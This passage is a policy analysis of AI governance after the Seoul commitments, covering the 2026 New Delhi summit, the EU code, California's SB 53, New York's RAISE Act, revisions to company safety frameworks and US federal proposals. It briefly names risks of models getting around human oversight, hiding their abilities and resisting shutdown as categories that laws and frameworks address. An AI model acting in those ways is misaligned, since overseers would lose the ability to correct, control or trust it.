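The summit ran from 16 to 21 February. Perrigo (2026) observed in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that it was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for the host as a diplomatic meeting, which was also true of Paris. Nolan (2026) reported a $200 billion boost alongside the declaration in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*.

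This time the United States and the United Kingdom signed, as did China. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Press totals vary slightly, from 86 countries in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) to 89 in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). Of the six states that signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement but were missing from the Paris list, only Türkiye was also missing from this one.

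The wording of the New Delhi declaration helps explain why Washington could accept it. In Paris the Americans had reportedly objected to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and to the role of the United Nations, and the declaration mentions none of the three. It also omits the words "safety" and "risk", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" projects that others can choose to join, such as a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI.

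Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, which concerned global governance and national security. The New Delhi text has even less on governance, and on security it contains only general remarks about making AI systems secure. If those reasons had been decisive in Paris, they should have kept Britain from signing in New Delhi too. The obvious difference is that the United States signed in New Delhi. Britain's decision to sign makes its official explanation for Paris less convincing, but does not prove that it followed Washington there, because it may also have wanted to please India or decided that refusing twice would look odd.

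In the passage closest to the Seoul commitments, the signatories recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". "Recognise the importance of" is a little more approving than "note", which leaders had used in Seoul and Paris. But "industry-led voluntary measures" could refer to almost any pledge by any company, and the passage contains no task for anybody.

American officials had become more hostile to international rules in the meantime. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS. In New Delhi he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI". The United States also did not back the second International AI Safety Report, which came out earlier that month. A declaration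 made up of optional projects did not conflict with these positions.

### A new set of company promises

On 19 February a group of companies announced the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which differ from the Seoul commitments by one word in name but considerably in content. The companies promised to improve how they measure the use of AI in the real economy and how they test it across languages and cultures. The Asia Group, a consultancy, names eleven of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers, Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

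The safety institutes' joint exercise had shown that testing in more languages has some value for safety. But the new commitments contained no thresholds and no rule about when to stop. Perrigo noted that they did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate action on AI risks.

Seven of the eleven companies had signed in Seoul, and all seven had published a framework by March 2025. Each could have pointed to its framework if an Indian official had asked for an update. The companies' leaders also spoke openly about how quickly they expected AI to advance. Sam Altman told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years.

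Paris probably contributed to this silence. France was the first host to let the Seoul deadline pass without a review, and India, its co-chair, could see that the omission had not hurt France's relations with the companies or with most governments. But India had its own reasons for holding a summit about development, and it would very likely have chosen similar themes even if the Paris meeting had been more careful. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment described a more basic difficulty to Perrigo. Nearly all frontier development takes place in the United States, with a little in China, so other governments have few means of forcing anyone to coordinate.

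### Évian and the United Nations

In June 2026, France had a second chance to follow up on the Seoul commitments when it hosted the G7 leaders at Évian. It invited executives from several AI companies to a working lunch, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral, all of which had signed the commitments or belonged to a company that had. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lunch covered regulation, networks and infrastructure. The leaders adopted nine declarations, and the most substantial one on AI was about protecting children. They mentioned neither the Seoul commitments nor the updated reporting framework for the Hiroshima code, the voluntary code for AI developers, although the G7's digital ministers had marked that update a month earlier.

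The two UN bodies that governments had supported in the Paris statement began work that summer. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 member states invited alongside companies, academics and civil society. One of its four themes was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". In more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

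That split helps explain both the Paris and New Delhi agendas, and suggests that Bouverot had judged her guests' priorities correctly. It also means that a meeting where each state has an equal say is unlikely to make company safety frameworks a high priority unless a few states insist.

The 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report to the dialogue. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling the agents lagged behind. It also restated the evidence dilemma from the International AI Safety Report. Governments heard this in plenary, whereas in Paris Bengio had presented his earlier report away from the leaders. But the co-chairs again declined to recommend policies, saying this would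 politicise the evidence, so governments had no recommendations to accept or reject.

Tanner and colleagues do not mention the Seoul commitments in their account of the dialogue or the panel's report. A White House senior adviser spoke for the United States and stressed adoption and economic growth. The dialogue will meet once more, in New York in May 2027, and has no mandate beyond that, while the panel has three years.

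### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in the Bletchley series in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that the Swiss want developing countries to take part fully and want closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses. Albert Rösti, the minister who announced the dates, said AI governance must be operational.

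The Swiss government outlined its plans for the 2027 Geneva AI summit in August. According to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026), the motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a driver of innovation and welfare, and the reliable, responsible development and use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the CERN physics laboratory until 2025, will lead the preparations. The budget is almost six million francs, and the government says that sponsors must have no influence.

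A session on the company frameworks would fit under the second priority, and someone who has managed a laboratory with many member states should be well able to run one. But the August outline does not guarantee such a session. If one is held, it will be more than three years after the companies signed and more than two years after their deadline.

### Still no official stocktake

As far as the public record shows, no government or international body has published a stocktake of the Seoul commitments. The nearest equivalents are still the ITU's count, which it took from The Midas Project, and the International AI Safety Report's general comparison of the frameworks.

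The reason is that nobody had taken on the job of following up at the Seoul summit, and each later host inherited a list of promises it had not negotiated. By 2026 follow-up was also becoming less urgent for officials, because several jurisdictions had started to require the same documents by law.

### From promise to legal duty

Although the US government resisted state regulation and the summits turned towards investment and adoption, lawmakers who wanted to regulate frontier AI settled on much the same tool, a duty to have and publish a safety framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this as an emerging consensus. Three sets of rules matter most here.

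The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that decline must satisfy the Act by other means. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, directly impose a duty to publish safety frameworks.

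| | Seoul commitments | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million a year | Broadly the same developers as in California |
| What they must produce | A framework with thresholds and a rule for stopping | A framework with risk tiers, and a report on each model | A framework, and a report with each new model | A framework |
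| Who receives it | The public, with sensitive details for "trusted actors" | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | The public, with incident reports to a state office | The public, with incident reports to a state office |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
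| Position in December 2026 | Deadline long past | AI Office able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 goes beyond the Seoul text by letting California fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, as well as for failing to publish one. Suppose a company promises a month of outside testing before each release and then ships a model after a week of testing. The state's attorney general could take the company to court, whereas a journalist could only point out the broken promise under the Seoul commitments.

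California's SB 53 also addresses two gaps in the Seoul text. It requires frameworks to cover companies' internal use of their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It also lets companies redact trade secrets or security details only if they describe what kind of material they removed and why, whereas the Seoul text let them withhold sensitive information without listing what they had left out.

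The California and New York laws have the same weakness as the Seoul commitments, since they let companies set their own risk thresholds. A company can lower its threshold as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, which California requires within 30 days. SB 53 also has no counterpart to paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, in which the companies promised to stop if they could not reduce a risk enough. New York's legislature had passed a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed it. The EU code comes closest to the Seoul wording. Its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves.

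The penalties also differ. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while California could seek $1 million per violation from the same company. But the public learns more from California's law, because under the EU code companies send the full framework to a regulator and publish only a summary, and only if doing so helps to manage the risks.

New York may eventually produce the closest thing to an official stocktake of the Seoul commitments. The RAISE Act creates an office within the state's financial regulator that will assess large developers and report every year. The office will assess compliance with state law and will have no reason to examine Korean or French companies, but it could cover most of the large American signatories.

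None of these laws was a response to the Paris summit. The AI Act had entered into force in August 2024, and independent experts were already drafting the code when leaders met. SB 53 grew out of the argument over SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed five months before the summit. The lack of follow-up in Paris may have strengthened the case for legislation, as some of the summit's critics hoped, but legislators were already at work. The Seoul commitments influenced the laws more than Paris did, because they had given companies time to write frameworks that legislators could use as a model.

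The laws' survival was uncertain for much of 2026. The EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, according to Tanner and colleagues, but these are separate from the Act's rules for general-purpose models. In the United States, the threat was a federal law that would override state laws.

### What happened to the frameworks

The rush of new frameworks before the Paris summit did not recur. In December 2025, METR still counted twelve companies with frameworks, and Mistral was still not among them. Mistral did sign the EU code, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Cohere. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Mistral could therefore have a framework that the AI Office has read but the public has not, so citizens who want to know when it would hold back a model are not much better off than in 2025.

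California's law does little to fill the gap, because its revenue limit exempts smaller companies. Inflection AI and Mistral probably fell below that limit in the law's first year. The new American laws therefore did not cover most of the signatories that had failed to deliver by the Paris summit.

Among companies that did have frameworks, the changes went in both directions.

- OpenAI published the update it had promised at the time of the Paris summit in April 2025. It added new categories of risk for research, such as models that hide their abilities, and dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework. It also announced that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".
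- xAI replaced its draft with a final document in August 2025, about three months later than it had said it would.
- Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation and more on models that might resist attempts to direct them or shut them down.
- Anthropic made the largest change. In 2023 it had promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". Its new policy of February 2026 replaced that with a more conditional promise to delay development if Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. It also added regular public reports on risk.

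OpenAI attached conditions to its new clause, including that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Even so, lowering safeguards because a competitor has done so is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul text, and Anthropic's new policy raises the same difficulty. Both companies did keep the Seoul promise to be open about such changes, since anyone could compare the old and new versions.

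Anthropic's explanation bears on whether Paris weakened the promises. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to keep commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. The company also cited a political climate that had moved towards competitiveness and growth, with little federal progress on safety. Politics therefore played a part by the company's own account, but it was referring to Washington, and the Paris summit was at most one sign of that climate.

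The order of events also suggests that competition, more than the loss of summit pressure, led companies to loosen their safety frameworks. xAI completed the draft it had rushed out for Paris. OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their frameworks, though they had published them well before anyone set a deadline, and they were among the companies competing most closely.

### Washington changes its tone

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in American policy to Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026, fourteen months after Vance's speech. Mythos had unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Until then, Bullock writes, the White House had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security, and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. The administration changed its position because of a new model,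 and it is difficult to see how a better summit in Paris would have changed it sooner.

The first formal step came on 2 June, when Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. It expressly ruled out compulsory licences. Ministers in Seoul had wanted shared thresholds for severe risk, but two years later the US government was setting its own threshold and keeping it secret. Tanner and colleagues also found it unclear whether early access would lead to any testing, because the order gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying the model.

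On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026). According to Mascellino (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), the standards cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

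The six signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. All of them, or a company they now owned, had also joined the Seoul commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had signed in Seoul but were not among the six.

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October. It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In early December it agreed dates with the companies, which no summit had done since Seoul. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January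 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

This design is in some respects better than Seoul's because it requires an outside auditor. The task force also deals regularly with the companies, so it can ask them in January which have delivered. But the dated promises do not include a threshold or a point at which to stop, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The public will learn the answers only if the task force publishes them, a step France left out.

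The accord also suggests that voluntary commitments had not lost political support for good. Nineteen months after its vice president mocked "hand-wringing about safety," the administration was collecting safety promises from most of the same companies. It negotiated new promises but did not ask what had become of the old ones.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress had spent the summer on a different plan, the Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in draft in June 2026. According to ArcaMax, it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in California, to establish public safety frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years.

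Bullock thought the plan was the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, largely agreed. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced one part of the plan separately as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

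*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act had receded, at least in these bills.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test the models | Main difference |
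|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

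The draft SAFE AI Act would give the government decisions that the Seoul text had left to companies. The government would set the standards, test models before companies used them, even internally, and decide whether they could be released. It could also limit the growth of a company's AI capabilities, which would in effect allow it to forbid the company from fully automating AI research.

Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. It is also the only one with support from both parties, though Maloy is its only Republican supporter. Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act.

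Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their proposals. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, except its emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if the next Congress passed it in March 2027, those measures would not start until September 2028, more than four years after the companies made their promises in Seoul.
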